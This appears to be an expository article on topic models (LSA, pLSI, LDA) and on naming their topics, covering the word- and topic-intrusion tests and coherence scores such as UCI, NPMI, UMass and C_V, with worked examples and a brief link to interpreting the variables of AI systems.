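# Naming Learned Concepts: Topic Labels, Intrusion Tests and Their Lessons for Brain-Like World Models

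## What a topic is and how people first named topics

Topic models are statistical methods that sort a large collection of texts into themes without anyone specifying the themes in advance. Researchers run them on newspaper archives, scientific abstracts and other collections too big to read. Each theme, called a *topic*, is a probability distribution over words that the model learns from the collection. The model outputs a topic as a long list of numbers with only an index, such as "Topic 43", so someone has to give it a *label*, a word or short phrase meant to describe what it is about. Since the early 2000s, researchers have labeled topics first by hand and then by algorithm, and they have built tests to find out whether other people see the same thing in a topic. Researchers have since taken up the same question for the internal variables of neural networks, which also come without names.

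### From word counts to topics

A topic model uses very little of a text. It ignores the order of the words and works from a table of how often each word occurs in each document. Steyvers and Griffiths, in *Probabilistic Topic Models*, explain the idea with three documents of eight words each and a vocabulary of five words:

| | money | loan | bank | river | stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
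| Document 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Document 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Behind the model is a simple story about where such documents come from. Suppose there are two topics. Topic 1 gives a probability of one third each to "money", "loan" and "bank", and Topic 2 gives one third each to "river", "stream" and "bank". Every document has its own mixture of the two. To produce a word, pick a topic according to the document's mixture, then draw a word from that topic. The probability of a word w in a document is therefore

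P(w) = Σⱼ P(w | topic j) × P(topic j)

where the sum runs over all topics. Document 2 mixes the topics half and half, so "money" has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/6. "Bank" has 1/3, because both topics supply it. One word can thus carry different senses in different topics, and one document can be about several things.

In practice nobody knows the topics beforehand, so fitting the model means working from the word counts to the topics and mixtures that best account for them. Griffiths and Steyvers did this in *Finding scientific topics* (2004) with Gibbs sampling, which starts by assigning each word occurrence to a random topic. It then goes through the occurrences one at a time, removes the current assignment and draws a new one. The probability of drawing a topic is proportional to the share of that topic's occurrences, across all documents, that are this word, multiplied by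 the share of the document's other words currently assigned to that topic.

For example, suppose the sampler has assigned every word correctly and reaches the one "bank" in Document 2 that came from the river topic. Not counting this word, 5 of the 13 words in Topic 1 are "bank", and 5 of the other 7 words in Document 2 belong to Topic 1. For Topic 2, the fractions are 3 of 10 and 2 of 7. Multiplying each topic's fractions, without some small smoothing constants, gives 0.275 for Topic 1 and 0.086 for Topic 2, so the sampler moves this "bank" to Topic 1 with a probability of about 76%. That move would be a reasonable mistake, because the counts don't record which topic actually produced each "bank".

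Such errors mostly disappear over many passes. Steyvers and Griffiths generated 16 documents from the two topics, which each gave each of their three words a probability of one third. After 64 passes, the sampler estimated the probabilities in Topic 1 as 0.32 for "money", 0.29 for "loan" and 0.39 for "bank", and those in Topic 2 as 0.25 for "river", 0.40 for "stream" and 0.35 for "bank".

The model outputs only these numbers and a mixture of topics for each document. Calling Topic 1 "the money topic" adds an interpretation that is not in the output. The numbering of the topics is also arbitrary. Griffiths and Steyvers point out that renumbering them leaves every prediction of the model unchanged, so Topic 1 in one run need not resemble Topic 1 in the next.

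### From latent semantic analysis to LDA

The first method in this line did not need names. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) aimed to improve document search, where a query fails if it and the document use different words for the same thing. The demonstration used the titles of nine technical memos, five on human-computer interaction and four on graph theory. It applied singular value decomposition to X, the table of word counts, rewriting it as a product of three matrices, T S D′. Keeping only the largest values in S approximates the table with a few dimensions and gives every word and document a position in them. With two dimensions, the query "human computer interaction" landed close to all five relevant titles, including two that shared no indexed word with it.

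For real collections they used 50 to 100 dimensions, which they loosely described as artificial concepts. They wrote that they "make no attempt to interpret the underlying factors". This was fine for search, because a dimension can be useful there even if nobody knows what it means.

Hofmann objected in *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis* (1999) that the method lacked a proper statistical basis and that its directions had no obvious interpretation. The approximated table can contain negative word counts. His alternative, usually called pLSI (probabilistic latent semantic indexing), treats each document as a mixture of word distributions, as in the toy example above.

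A distribution over words is convenient because one can print it. Hofmann fitted 128 such distributions to 1,568 abstracts about clustering and showed some of them as lists of their ten most probable word stems. Two of the lists included "segment", one alongside "imag", "textur", "tissu" and "brain", and the other alongside "speaker", "speech" and "recogni". The words in such a list, usually five to ten, are called the topic's *top words*, and people have used them to inspect topics ever since.

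pLSI had a technical flaw, which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, set out to repair. It stores a separate mixture for each document in the training collection. With k topics, V words and M documents that makes kV + kM parameters, so the model grows with the collection and tends to overfit, and it has no natural way to assign a probability to a new document. Latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, instead treats each document's mixture as a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible mixtures. All documents share it, and the count falls to k + kV however large the collection gets. LDA became the standard topic model, and later work generally starts from it or compares itself with it.

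In a footnote, Blei and colleagues explain that they call these variables "topics" to draw on intuitions about text, and that they "make no epistemological claims" about them beyond their use in representing distributions over words. So "topic" was a convenient name, though many later users read more into it than Blei and colleagues did.

### Naming by hand

The same paper contains an early example of naming by hand. Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 newswire articles and printed the top fifteen words of four of them under headings they had chosen themselves: "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education". The "Education" list begins with "school", "students", "schools", "education" and "teachers", which fit the name, but it later includes "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti". Manigat and Namphy were Haitian leaders of the 1980s. The model had apparently merged two kinds of news story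 into one distribution, and a person who saw only the top five words could not tell.

Researchers who use topic models in other fields name topics in much the same way. *The recipes of Philosophy of Science*, a study of a philosophy journal's articles from 1934 to 2015, describes the usual procedure. Researchers label each topic with what its most probable words seem to convey, and if the words are not enough, they look up the documents in which the topic is most prominent. Sometimes the words make the name easy to choose. *A Computational Approach to Qualitative Analysis in Large Textual Datasets* gives the example of a topic with the words "genetic embryo somatic dna", which an analyst could label "reproductive genetics".

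Other topics need more guesswork. *Diversity in Psychological Research Activities* sorts abstracts about visual search, the study of how people find things in a scene, and interprets each topic from five word stems. One list is "patient", "control", "impair", "deficit", "neglect", and the paper says these words "probably refer to" unilateral spatial neglect, a disorder in which patients ignore one side of space. That is a good guess, but it depends on knowing the disorder. Another list is "respons", "process", "relat", "stimulus", "compon", which is general enough to fit much of experimental psychology.

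By 2007 the practice had critics. Mei, Shen and Zhai (2007), in *Automatic Labeling of Multinomial Topic Models*, observed that researchers either let the top words stand as a crude label or wrote something better by hand, and they were unhappy with both. Their example is a topic from database research whose leading words are "views" and "view" at 0.10 each, "materialized" and "maintenance" at 0.05 each, and "warehouse" at 0.03. A database expert would recognise materialized views, stored copies of query results, and might write "materialized view" or "data warehouse". An outsider can do very little with the list. (The five words also account for only a third of the topic's probability, and the rest is out of sight.)

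Mei and colleagues acknowledged that hand-written labels are easier to understand, but argued that they take a lot of work, are too slow for tasks such as summarizing search results as they appear, and are easily biased towards the writer's personal opinions. They considered this bias more serious than the work involved and proposed generating labels automatically instead.

Deerwester and colleagues, arguing for better search, cited a finding that two people choose the same main keyword for a single well-known object less than 20% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about topics, because it comes from naming familiar objects. But there is little reason to expect more agreement on names for topics, since people can usually agree on which object they are looking at but may not agree on what a topic is about.

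The topics themselves can also change from one run to the next. Steyvers and Griffiths fitted 100 topics twice to the same 37,651 educational texts, from two different random starting points, and paired up the results. Most topics were recognisable in both runs. The worst-matched pair both had "money" as the top word, but one continued with "gold", "poor", "found" and "rich", and the other with "pay", "bank", "income" and "interest". A careful person might label the first "wealth and poverty" and the second "banking and taxes", and each label would be accurate for its own run.

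### What researchers measured

There was no official list of the topics in a collection, so researchers could not check labels against correct answers. They could measure statistical fit, and the standard measure was *held-out likelihood*, the probability a fitted model assigns to documents outside its training set. Take the two toy topics and a new document, "money bank river", and suppose it mixes the topics evenly. Its probability is 1/6 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/108. Researchers often convert this into *perplexity*, the inverse of the geometric average of the probability per word, for which lower is better. Here it is the cube root of 108, about 4.8, which is only slightly better than the 5 that uniform guessing among five words would score. For "money bank loan", drawn entirely from Topic 1, the perplexity is 3.

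A full calculation for LDA averages over all the mixtures the document might have. Nobody can do this exactly for real documents, and Wallach, Murray and colleagues (2009) showed in *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models* that the commonly used estimates were unlikely to be accurate.

Even a perfect estimate of how well a model predicts words would not show whether its topics can be named, because a topic that no human can make sense of scores just as well if it helps prediction. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues complained that such measures ignore the model's internal representation, and that most papers showed a few topics or just asserted that they were meaningful. They instead asked people to spot an intruder, a word or topic inserted where it did not belong.

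Two further quantities turn up throughout the work on labels. *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution q departs from another distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) × log [p(w) / q(w)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. To see how well the sampler recovered Topic 1, let p be the true probabilities of one third each and q the estimates 0.32, 0.29 and 0.39. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 1/3 × (0.041 + 0.139 − 0.157), or about 0.008, so the estimates are very close to the true probabilities. Swapping p and q generally changes the answer, so people often average the two directions. Steyvers and Griffiths did this for their repeated runs and found a divergence of 9.4 between the two "money" topics. Hofmann notes that fitting a model by maximizing likelihood also amounts to minimizing the KL divergence between the observed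 word frequencies and the model.

*Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, concerns a pair of words. It measures how much more often they occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

The probabilities come from counting in a text collection, called the *reference corpus*. Suppose each of two words appears in 1% of its documents, so that p(x) = p(y) = 0.01, and both appear together in 0.2%, so that p(x, y) = 0.002. If the words were independent, they would appear together in 0.01% of documents. They appear together 20 times as often as that, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0.

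Raw PMI favours rare words. Two words that each occur in 1% of documents, and always together, score 4.6, while a pair that always occurs together but is a hundred times rarer scores 9.2. *Normalised PMI*, or NPMI, corrects for this by dividing PMI by −log p(x, y). Pairs that always occur together then score 1, independent pairs score 0, and pairs that never occur together score −1 by convention. For example, a pair with a PMI of 3.0 and a −log p(x, y) of 6.2 has an NPMI of about 0.48.

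LDA also works on data other than text. Blei and colleagues ran it on film ratings, with viewers as documents and films as words, and Griffiths and Steyvers ran it on tiny images, with pixels as words. Any system that learns hidden variables to make predictions will leave them unnamed, so anyone auditing the system to check what it represents before trusting it must supply the names. With text, the auditor can at least read each topic's top words. For a variable inside a neural network, or inside the world model of a future AI built on the principles of the human brain, the only evidence may be a set of situations in which the variable was active. A plausible but wrong name is then worse than a number, because the auditor will check what the name describes and believe they have checked the variable.

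## The word-intrusion and topic-intrusion tests of 2009

A person might disagree with a fitted topic model's topics or with the mixture of topics it gives each document. Chang and colleagues made one test for each. In *word intrusion*, people look for a foreign word planted among a topic's top words. In *topic intrusion*, they look for a topic that the model did not assign to a given document. Both are odd-one-out puzzles that measure whether people find the planted item. This avoids asking them whether a topic makes sense, a question they could easily answer yes to out of politeness.

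### Word intrusion

To make a puzzle, Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words of a topic and added a sixth, the intruder. They drew the intruder at random from words with a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another. The first condition made the intruder unlikely to belong with the other five, and the second excluded rare words, which people might have picked just for being rare. They shuffled the six words and asked people to pick the one that was out of place, judging by meaning and not by grammar or spelling.

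Most people have no trouble with "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", an intruder has nothing to stand out from, and Chang and colleagues expected people to guess. Their score for a topic, *model precision*, is the share of people who pick the true intruder:

MP = (1/S) × Σₛ 1(person s picked the intruder)

S is the number of people, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If seven of eight people pick "apple" and one picks "horse", the model precision is 7/8, or 0.875. People guessing at random among six words would average 0.17, and four or more of the eight would pick the intruder only about 3% of the time. So even a score of 0.5 is fairly good evidence that people see some pattern in the words.

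A topic can score below the level of guessing when most subjects agree that one of its real top words is the intruder. One LDA topic from the *New York Times* had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight subjects (87.5%) chose "taxis" as the intruder. At most one subject can have found the word that was actually planted, so the topic scored no higher than 0.125.

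This makes low scores harder to interpret than high ones. A list of four clearly related words and one stray can score lower than a list of five unrelated words, even though the first list is more useful to someone looking for a topic to name.

Words with several meanings also made the puzzles somewhat harder. Model precision had a correlation of −0.235 with the number of senses that WordNet, a dictionary database, lists for the words shown. A model can correctly put "bank" in both a money topic and a river topic, but a person who sees "bank" in a short list has to work out which sense is meant. Model precision had an even weaker correlation, 0.109, with the similarity of the words' meanings, calculated from WordNet.

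### Topic intrusion

In the second test, people had to pick which of four topics did not belong with a document. They saw the document's title and first 500 characters, followed by the topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three were the topics the model weighted most heavily in that document. The fourth, the intruder, was drawn at random from topics with a low weight there.

To save time, Chang and colleagues showed people only a snippet of each document, although the model had used the whole document. They argued that people are good at extrapolating, that newspaper and encyclopedia articles usually begin with an overview, and that someone using topics to search a collection would see a similar snippet.

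They could have counted hits again, but then every mistake would count the same. Someone who rejects a topic that makes up half of the document contradicts the model much more than someone who rejects one that makes up 4%. Their score, *topic log odds*, takes account of this:

TLO = (1/S) × Σₛ [log θ(true intruder) − log θ(topic picked by person s)]

θ is the weight that the model gives a topic in this document. A person who picks the true intruder contributes zero, and anyone who picks a topic with more weight contributes a negative number. In the slides for their talk, Chang and colleagues use an intruder with a weight of 0.05. Picking a topic of weight 0.15 instead costs 1.1, and picking one of weight 0.5 costs 2.3.

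Now suppose the intruder has a weight of 0.02. Six of eight people pick it, and the other two pick a topic of weight 0.30. Each of those two contributes log 0.02 − log 0.30 = −3.91 + 1.20 = −2.71, so the score is 2 × (−2.71) / 8, or about −0.68. For comparison, if the other two topics shown have weights of 0.50 and 0.10, people who picked at random among the four would average −1.88.

The score depends on the model's topic weights as well as on people's answers. If the intruder's weight were 0.002 and everyone answered as before, the score would drop from −0.68 to −1.25. A model that gives absent topics weights closer to zero therefore scores lower for the same human mistakes, which makes models harder to compare.

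In a 50-topic LDA model of Wikipedia, the article "Lindy Hop", about a swing dance, was among the high-scoring articles. Chang and colleagues explain that both people and the model can easily tie such a specific subject to one topic. The scoring method may also help, because if one topic takes up nearly the whole article, the other two assigned topics have little weight, and wrongly picking one of them as the intruder lowers the score only slightly.

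The article "Book" was at the low end. It covers history, science and commerce, and the model's topic mixture did not match the topics people saw in it. This may be partly because people read only a snippet, and the opening of an article on books probably won't mention everything covered later.

### The experiment

Chang and colleagues compared pLSI, LDA and the *correlated topic model*. Blei and Lafferty designed the third, described in *A Correlated Topic Model of Science* (2007), to fix a weakness of LDA. LDA's Dirichlet distribution treats the weights of different topics as nearly independent, even though an article about genetics is more likely to also be about disease than about X-ray astronomy.

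The correlated topic model instead draws one number per topic from a joint normal distribution, in which some of the numbers tend to rise and fall together. It then exponentiates the numbers and divides each result by their total to get weights. For example, if genetics gets 2, disease 1.5 and astronomy −1, the weights are about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. The mathematics is harder because the usual Gibbs sampling no longer works. But Blei and Lafferty found that the model fitted articles from *Science* better than LDA did, judged by its predictions for held-out documents, a standard measure at the time.

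The three models ran on 8,447 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, with about a million words, and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with about three million. Each model learned 50, 100 and 150 topics in separate runs, giving nine fitted models per collection. According to the slides, people judged 50 topics and 100 documents for each fitted model.

Before fitting the models, Chang and colleagues removed very common words, words that occurred in fewer than five documents, and all words that a program had tagged as proper nouns. They removed the proper nouns because people in early trials had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to solve the puzzles. This was sensible for the experiment, but the scores therefore describe tidier topics than many users get. For example, the strangest words in Blei and colleagues' "Education" topic from 2003, "Manigat" and "Namphy", are proper nouns.

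The subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. Eight workers did each job, which consisted of ten puzzles and paid between 7 and 15 cents. The intruder in a given puzzle could differ from one worker to the next. After answering, workers could look at the "correct" answer, disguised as another user's response. This was meant to keep the work interesting, and small trials suggested that it did not bias the answers.

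### Better predictions without better topics

Chang and colleagues measured prediction by fitting the models to 80% of each collection and testing them on the rest. The table gives the average log likelihood per word, where higher (closer to zero) is better, followed by the predictive rank. The rank is the average position of a document's words when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable under the model for that document, so lower is better.

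| Collection | Topics | LDA | Correlated topic model | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.321 / 784 | −7.334 / 789 | −7.338 / 796 |
| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.276 / 778 | −7.265 / 762 | −7.283 / 785 |
| *New York Times* | 150 | −7.248 / 777 | −7.247 / 756 | −7.238 / 770 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.526 / 962 | −7.533 / 937 | −7.538 / 976 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.463 / 936 | −7.439 / 880 | −7.475 / 952 |
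| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.427 / 930 | −7.387 / 852 | −7.436 / 945 |

Adding topics improved every model on both measures. The correlated topic model had the best rank in five of the six rows and the best likelihood in three, so it was narrowly the best predictor overall. Its largest lead over LDA in likelihood was on Wikipedia with 150 topics, where the likelihoods convert to perplexities of about 1,615 for the correlated topic model and 1,680 for LDA, a difference of 4%.

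The correlated topic model did worst on the tests with people. LDA had the highest model precision in most cases, and both LDA and pLSI generally beat the correlated topic model on topic log odds. Adding topics did not improve the human results either. The model precision of pLSI fell, which Chang and colleagues attributed to overfitting. On topic log odds, LDA and pLSI stayed about level, while the correlated topic model did worse as its likelihood improved.

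When Chang and colleagues plotted model precision against likelihood, the trend lines sloped downwards. They concluded that there is often a trade-off between likelihood and interpretability, and suggested that the finer topics of a larger model are less useful to people. In their slides, they stress that higher likelihood did not bring higher interpretability, either within one kind of model or across different kinds.

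Each trend line covers one kind of model on one collection, so it rests on three points, for 50, 100 and 150 topics. That is enough to show that a researcher can't choose the model with the best likelihood and assume that its topics will be the easiest to recognise, but not that improving the likelihood generally makes topics worse. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, also thought that eight people per topic were too few and used at least fifteen, although their average scores of 0.7 to 0.8 were close to the roughly 0.8 for LDA in 2009.

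People's answers were fairly consistent. In *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) collected about twelve more answers for each of 600 topics from the 2009 study. They randomly split each topic's answers into two groups and computed a score from each. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.74 for Wikipedia and 0.77 for the *New York Times*. So the scores mostly reflect something about the topics, but with a handful of people per topic, a difference between two topics can easily be noise.

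The fitted models' average model precision was roughly 0.65 to 0.80, at least about four times the level expected from guessing. Even the least successful models produced many topics in which participants could spot the intruding word. Chang and colleagues took these results as support for using topics to explore document collections.

### Intruders from related topics

Chang and colleagues offered a possible explanation for the correlated topic model's poor score. The model learns topics that are related to each other, so the intruder for one topic might come from a closely related one. A word about disease, for example, would be hard to spot as the intruder in a genetics topic. People would then miss it even if the topic itself were clear, and the topic would get a low score because the intruder was badly chosen.

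Some intruders fit the topic they were supposed to stand out from. Lau and colleagues, who also automated the test, had people rate the same topics directly on a three-point scale, without intruders, and looked for topics where the two methods gave different results. One topic consisted of "census", "ethnic", "female", "male" and "population", and the intruder was "village". Its rating was 0.92 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but its model precision was only 0.25. Another topic had "composer", "jazz", "music", "opera" and "piano", with "singer" as the intruder. It had a perfect rating but a model precision of 0.63. "Village" and "singer" are obviously bad intruders, though they may not account for the whole gap, since workers saw slightly different versions of each puzzle.

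The direct ratings suggest that related intruders were not the main reason for the correlated topic model's poor showing. If they had been, ratings made without any intruder should have put the models in a rather different order. But when averaged over all the topics of each fitted model, the ratings correlated closely with the model precisions, at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.92 for the *New York Times*. These correlations don't rule out some unfairness to the correlated topic model, because each one summarises nine models at once.

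For single topics, the correlation between the two methods was much lower, at 0.67 and 0.64. Word intrusion is therefore better for comparing whole models than for judging whether a particular topic is clear, but people have to name single topics.

### What a high score leaves open

A perfect score does not guarantee a coherent topic. Lau and colleagues found one puzzle with the words "choice", "count", "give", "i.e.", "simply" and "unionist". Everyone found the intruder, but the topic scored only 0.14 when people rated it without the intruder. The other five words have little in common, but the intruder was different enough to stand out.

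Morstatter and Liu (2016), in *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models*, made this objection systematically. They argued that word intrusion measures how far a topic's top words are from an outsider, not how close they are to each other. In their own Wikipedia experiment, one topic had the top words "canada", "canadian", "north", "ontario" and "http". Everybody found the intruder, "shipping", so "http" did not lower the score. "Taxis" was the same kind of defect, but it had lowered a topic's score to 0.125 or less because it looked odder than the planted word.

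To fix this, Morstatter and Liu had people pick two words instead of one. The first pick should be the intruder. If the other five words belong together, people have no good second choice and their second picks vary, but if one of the five doesn't belong, the second picks concentrate on it. The score is the entropy of the second picks, which is high when they are spread evenly. The Canada topic scored 0.202, while "film, series, show, television, films" scored 1.000. Across the 185 topics, the new score had a correlation of only 0.09 with model precision, the score from the original test, so the two were almost unrelated.

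Both versions use only the top five words, so the "Education" topic of 2003 would probably have done very well, even though words about Haitian politics appear further down its list. Topic intrusion shows a little more, with eight words per topic and a real document to compare them with, but it still leaves out most of the distribution.

Participants didn't have to name the topic in either test. People can find "apple" among "dog, cat, horse, pig, cow" whether they think of the rest as animals, mammals or farm animals. Each of the eight participants could have a different name in mind, and the topic would still score 1 if they all picked "apple". The intruder rules out only names that would also cover it, and few names for this topic would also cover "apple".

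Checking a particular name for a topic requires intruders that a slightly wrong name would include. Deciding between "mammals" and "farm animals", for example, would require a word such as "whale", which fits only the first name. Chang and colleagues had good reason to avoid intruders that close to the topic, because they wanted to know whether people saw any pattern at all.

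## Scores that predict human judgments of topics, 2010 to 2018

Intrusion tests need human judges, whose answers only cover the topics they saw, so someone who tries twenty settings of a topic model would have to pay for twenty rounds of tests. From 2010, researchers therefore developed *coherence scores*, which a computer calculates from a topic's top words to predict how people would judge the topic.

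The successful scores count how often the top words occur together in a reference corpus. They all rest on the assumption that words people find related also occur near each other, as "moon" and "planet" presumably do. But some related words rarely appear in the same passage, and some unrelated words often do, for instance because a newspaper prints the same standard notice every day.

### Counting word pairs in Wikipedia

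Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, fitted LDA to 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books and selected 237 of the topics at random. Nine people rated each topic on a three-point scale from "useless" to "useful". They were told that one sign of a useful topic was that they could easily think of a short label for it. All nine gave the top rating to "space, earth, moon, science, scientist, light, nasa, mission, planet, mars" and the bottom rating to "king, bond, berry, bill, ray, rate, james, treas, byrd, key".

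Newman and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings with fifteen methods. Nine used WordNet, four used Wikipedia and two sent the top words to Google. The most consistent method was also one of the simplest. It slides a window of ten words over about two million Wikipedia articles, counts how many windows contain each word and each pair of words, and averages the PMI of all pairs. Later papers call this the UCI score:

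C_UCI = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ PMI(wᵢ, wⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of the N top words, so ten words give 45 pairs. The score had a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the topics, of 0.77 with the human ratings for both news and books. Counting matches in the titles of Google results did slightly better on news, at 0.80, but reached only 0.51 on books.

For comparison, Newman and colleagues correlated each person's ratings with the combined ratings of the other eight. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the collection and on how they combined the ratings. They treated this as the upper bound for the task, but a program can exceed it and still be a worse judge of topics than the group, because the average of nine people's ratings is steadier than one person's ratings.

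### Two topics scored by hand

Lau and colleagues recommended replacing PMI with NPMI because PMI is biased towards rare words. People gave perfect ratings to both "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" and "college, education, school, student, university". In the Wikipedia text that Lau and colleagues used, "college" is about nine times as common as "cell". With both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two topics had close NPMI scores, 0.59 and 0.57, but their PMI scores were 0.61 and 0.38.

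Lau and colleagues also give an example of a clear topic, "farmers, farm, food, rice, agriculture", and of an unclear one, "stories, undated, receive, scheduled, clients". To score them by hand, suppose that the reference corpus has a million windows and that each of the ten words occurs in 1,000 of them. By chance, two words would then share one window. If they actually share c windows, their PMI is log c, and

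NPMI = log c / log(1,000,000 / c)

Sharing 10 windows gives 2.30 / 11.51 = 0.20, and sharing 100 gives 4.61 / 9.21 = 0.50. The counts below are invented to show how the pairs add up.

| Windows shared by a pair | NPMI of the pair | Pairs in the "farmers" topic | Pairs in the "stories" topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average NPMI** | | **0.30** | **−0.06** |

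The "farmers" topic scores (4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.20) / 10 = 0.30. The "stories" topic scores (2 × 0.20 − 1) / 10 = −0.06, because the one pair that never occurs together outweighs the two that do. For comparison, Hoyle and colleagues fitted 50 LDA topics to Wikipedia articles and calculated NPMI from 4.6 million articles. Their topics averaged 0.16, and the three best scored between 0.27 and 0.39.

The "stories" words look like the remains of a notice from a news agency to its clients. If so, the model grouped them because they occur together in the agency's articles, and they might score well if counted there instead of in Wikipedia. Newman and colleagues made a similar point about their own useless topics, which were stable statistical features of the collections, not accidents of the model.

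### Counting in the collection itself

Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, argued that an outside reference corpus was unnecessary to score topics. They worked with 300,000 abstracts of medical research grants and related papers. Two experts from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke judged 148 topics, using each topic's thirty top words and typical grants and papers. They rated 90 topics good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad.

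The most common fault was what the experts called a "chained" topic, whose words connect pair by pair without forming one concept. For example, "acids" goes with both "fatty" and "nucleic", but fatty acids and nucleic acids are separate subjects. Mimno and colleagues reasoned that words from the two halves of such a topic would rarely share a document. Their score, known as UMass, counts whole documents in the collection that the model was fitted to:

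C_UMass = Σ log [(D(wₘ, wₗ) + 1) / D(wₗ)]

D(wₗ) is the number of documents that contain the word wₗ, and D(wₘ, wₗ) is the number that contain both words. The sum runs over all pairs in which wₗ ranks above wₘ in the topic. Each term estimates how likely a document is to contain the lower-ranked word if it contains the higher-ranked one, and the added 1 avoids the logarithm of zero. Scores are normally negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

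One of the lowest-scoring topics began with "aging", "lifespan", "globin", "age related" and "longevity". Mimno and colleagues report that 487 abstracts contain "aging" and 53 contain both "aging" and "lifespan", so that pair contributes log(54/487) = −2.2. No abstract contains both "aging" and "globin", so that pair contributes log(1/487) = −6.2. The ten pairs add up to −30.6, and the four that include "globin" account for −18.3 of it. More words about blood, such as "sickle cell", appeared further down the list, so the model had combined two subjects in one topic.

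In random pairs of one good topic and one intermediate or bad topic, the UMass score ranked the good one higher 87% of the time. Ranking topics by how many words the model assigned to them was right 79% of the time, and PMI only 64%. Eighteen of the twenty topics with the best UMass scores were good. The one bad topic among them combined "cortex", a part of the brain, with "fmri", a way of scanning it. The two words often appear in the same abstract, but the experts did not consider them one concept.

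UMass was also better than word intrusion at identifying bad topics. Mimno and colleagues gave the same topics to ten more experts as intrusion puzzles. One chained topic mixed words about cannabis with "cxcr4", an unrelated receptor. Eight of the ten experts picked the planted word, "virus", so this bad topic got a high intrusion score.

Mimno and colleagues also built a topic model designed to raise the UMass score directly. When it assigns a word to a topic, it also raises the topic's counts for other words that often appear in the same documents as that word. Its average score was higher than LDA's. The two original experts then judged about 100 topics from each model without knowing which model had produced them, and marked 13.5% of the new model's topics as bad, against 16.5% of LDA's. That difference could be due to chance, so the higher scores did not clearly mean fewer bad topics.

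The UMass score did much worse in the next validation. For *Evaluating Topic Coherence Using Distributional Semantics* (2013), Aletras and Stevenson collected ratings for 300 topics, 100 each from *New York Times* articles, newsgroup messages and biomedical papers. The three sets had 26, 24 and 12 raters respectively, and the raters of the biomedical topics came from medical and biomedical departments. The table shows the scores' rank correlations with the average ratings.

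| Score | *New York Times* | Newsgroups | Biomedical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average PMI | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Average NPMI | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| UMass | −0.39 | 0.34 | −0.40 |
| One person against the others | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

A negative correlation means that topics with better UMass scores tended to have worse ratings. Aletras and Stevenson attributed this to the size of the collections, which were much smaller than the one Mimno and colleagues had used.

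But size can't be the whole explanation. Röder, Both and Hinneburg (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures*, scored the same 100 biomedical topics, also with counts from the biomedical papers, and found a correlation of 0.51. They replaced the added 1 in the formula with a tiny constant, prepared the texts differently and used Pearson correlation, which compares values and not just ranks. A reported UMass score is therefore hard to interpret without these details.

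### Comparing patterns of co-occurrence

Average NPMI penalises a topic if two related words rarely appear together. Röder and colleagues give the example of two competing car brands, which few documents mention together, even though both often occur with words such as "road" and "speed". Aletras and Stevenson had already introduced a remedy for topics, which is to compare the other words that each word occurs with.

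Aletras and Stevenson represented each top word of a topic as a vector, a list of its PMI or NPMI values with every top word of that topic. They counted co-occurrences in Wikipedia within five words on either side. They measured the vectors' similarity by cosine, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With PMI in the vectors, the average cosine correlated at 0.76, 0.79 and 0.80 with the three sets of ratings, a modest improvement over average NPMI.

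Röder and colleagues took this further by splitting the known scores into interchangeable parts and trying 237,912 combinations and settings. They tested them on six sets of topics that earlier researchers had collected ratings for, four with 100 topics each and two with almost 1,100 each. The best combination was the C_V score:

C_V = (1/N) × Σ cos(v(wᵢ), V)

Here v(wᵢ) is the vector of NPMI values between the word wᵢ and all N top words, including itself, and V is the sum of the N vectors. So the score measures how closely each word's pattern of NPMI values matches that of the whole topic. The NPMI values come from a 110-word window, about the length of a long paragraph, that slides over Wikipedia.

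With the invented counts from before, C_V is 0.81 for the "farmers" topic and 0.40 for the "stories" topic. These scores can't be read on the same scale as NPMI, because unrelated words score above 0. A word always has an NPMI of 1 with itself, so N unrelated words, with an NPMI of 0 for every pair, score 1/√N, which is 0.45 for five words and 0.32 for ten. In a model of Wikipedia with 200 topics, Röder and colleagues found that the five worst ten-word topics scored between 0.27 and 0.35, about the same as unrelated words. One of them was "mark, paul, heart, take, read, harrison, follow, become, know, include".

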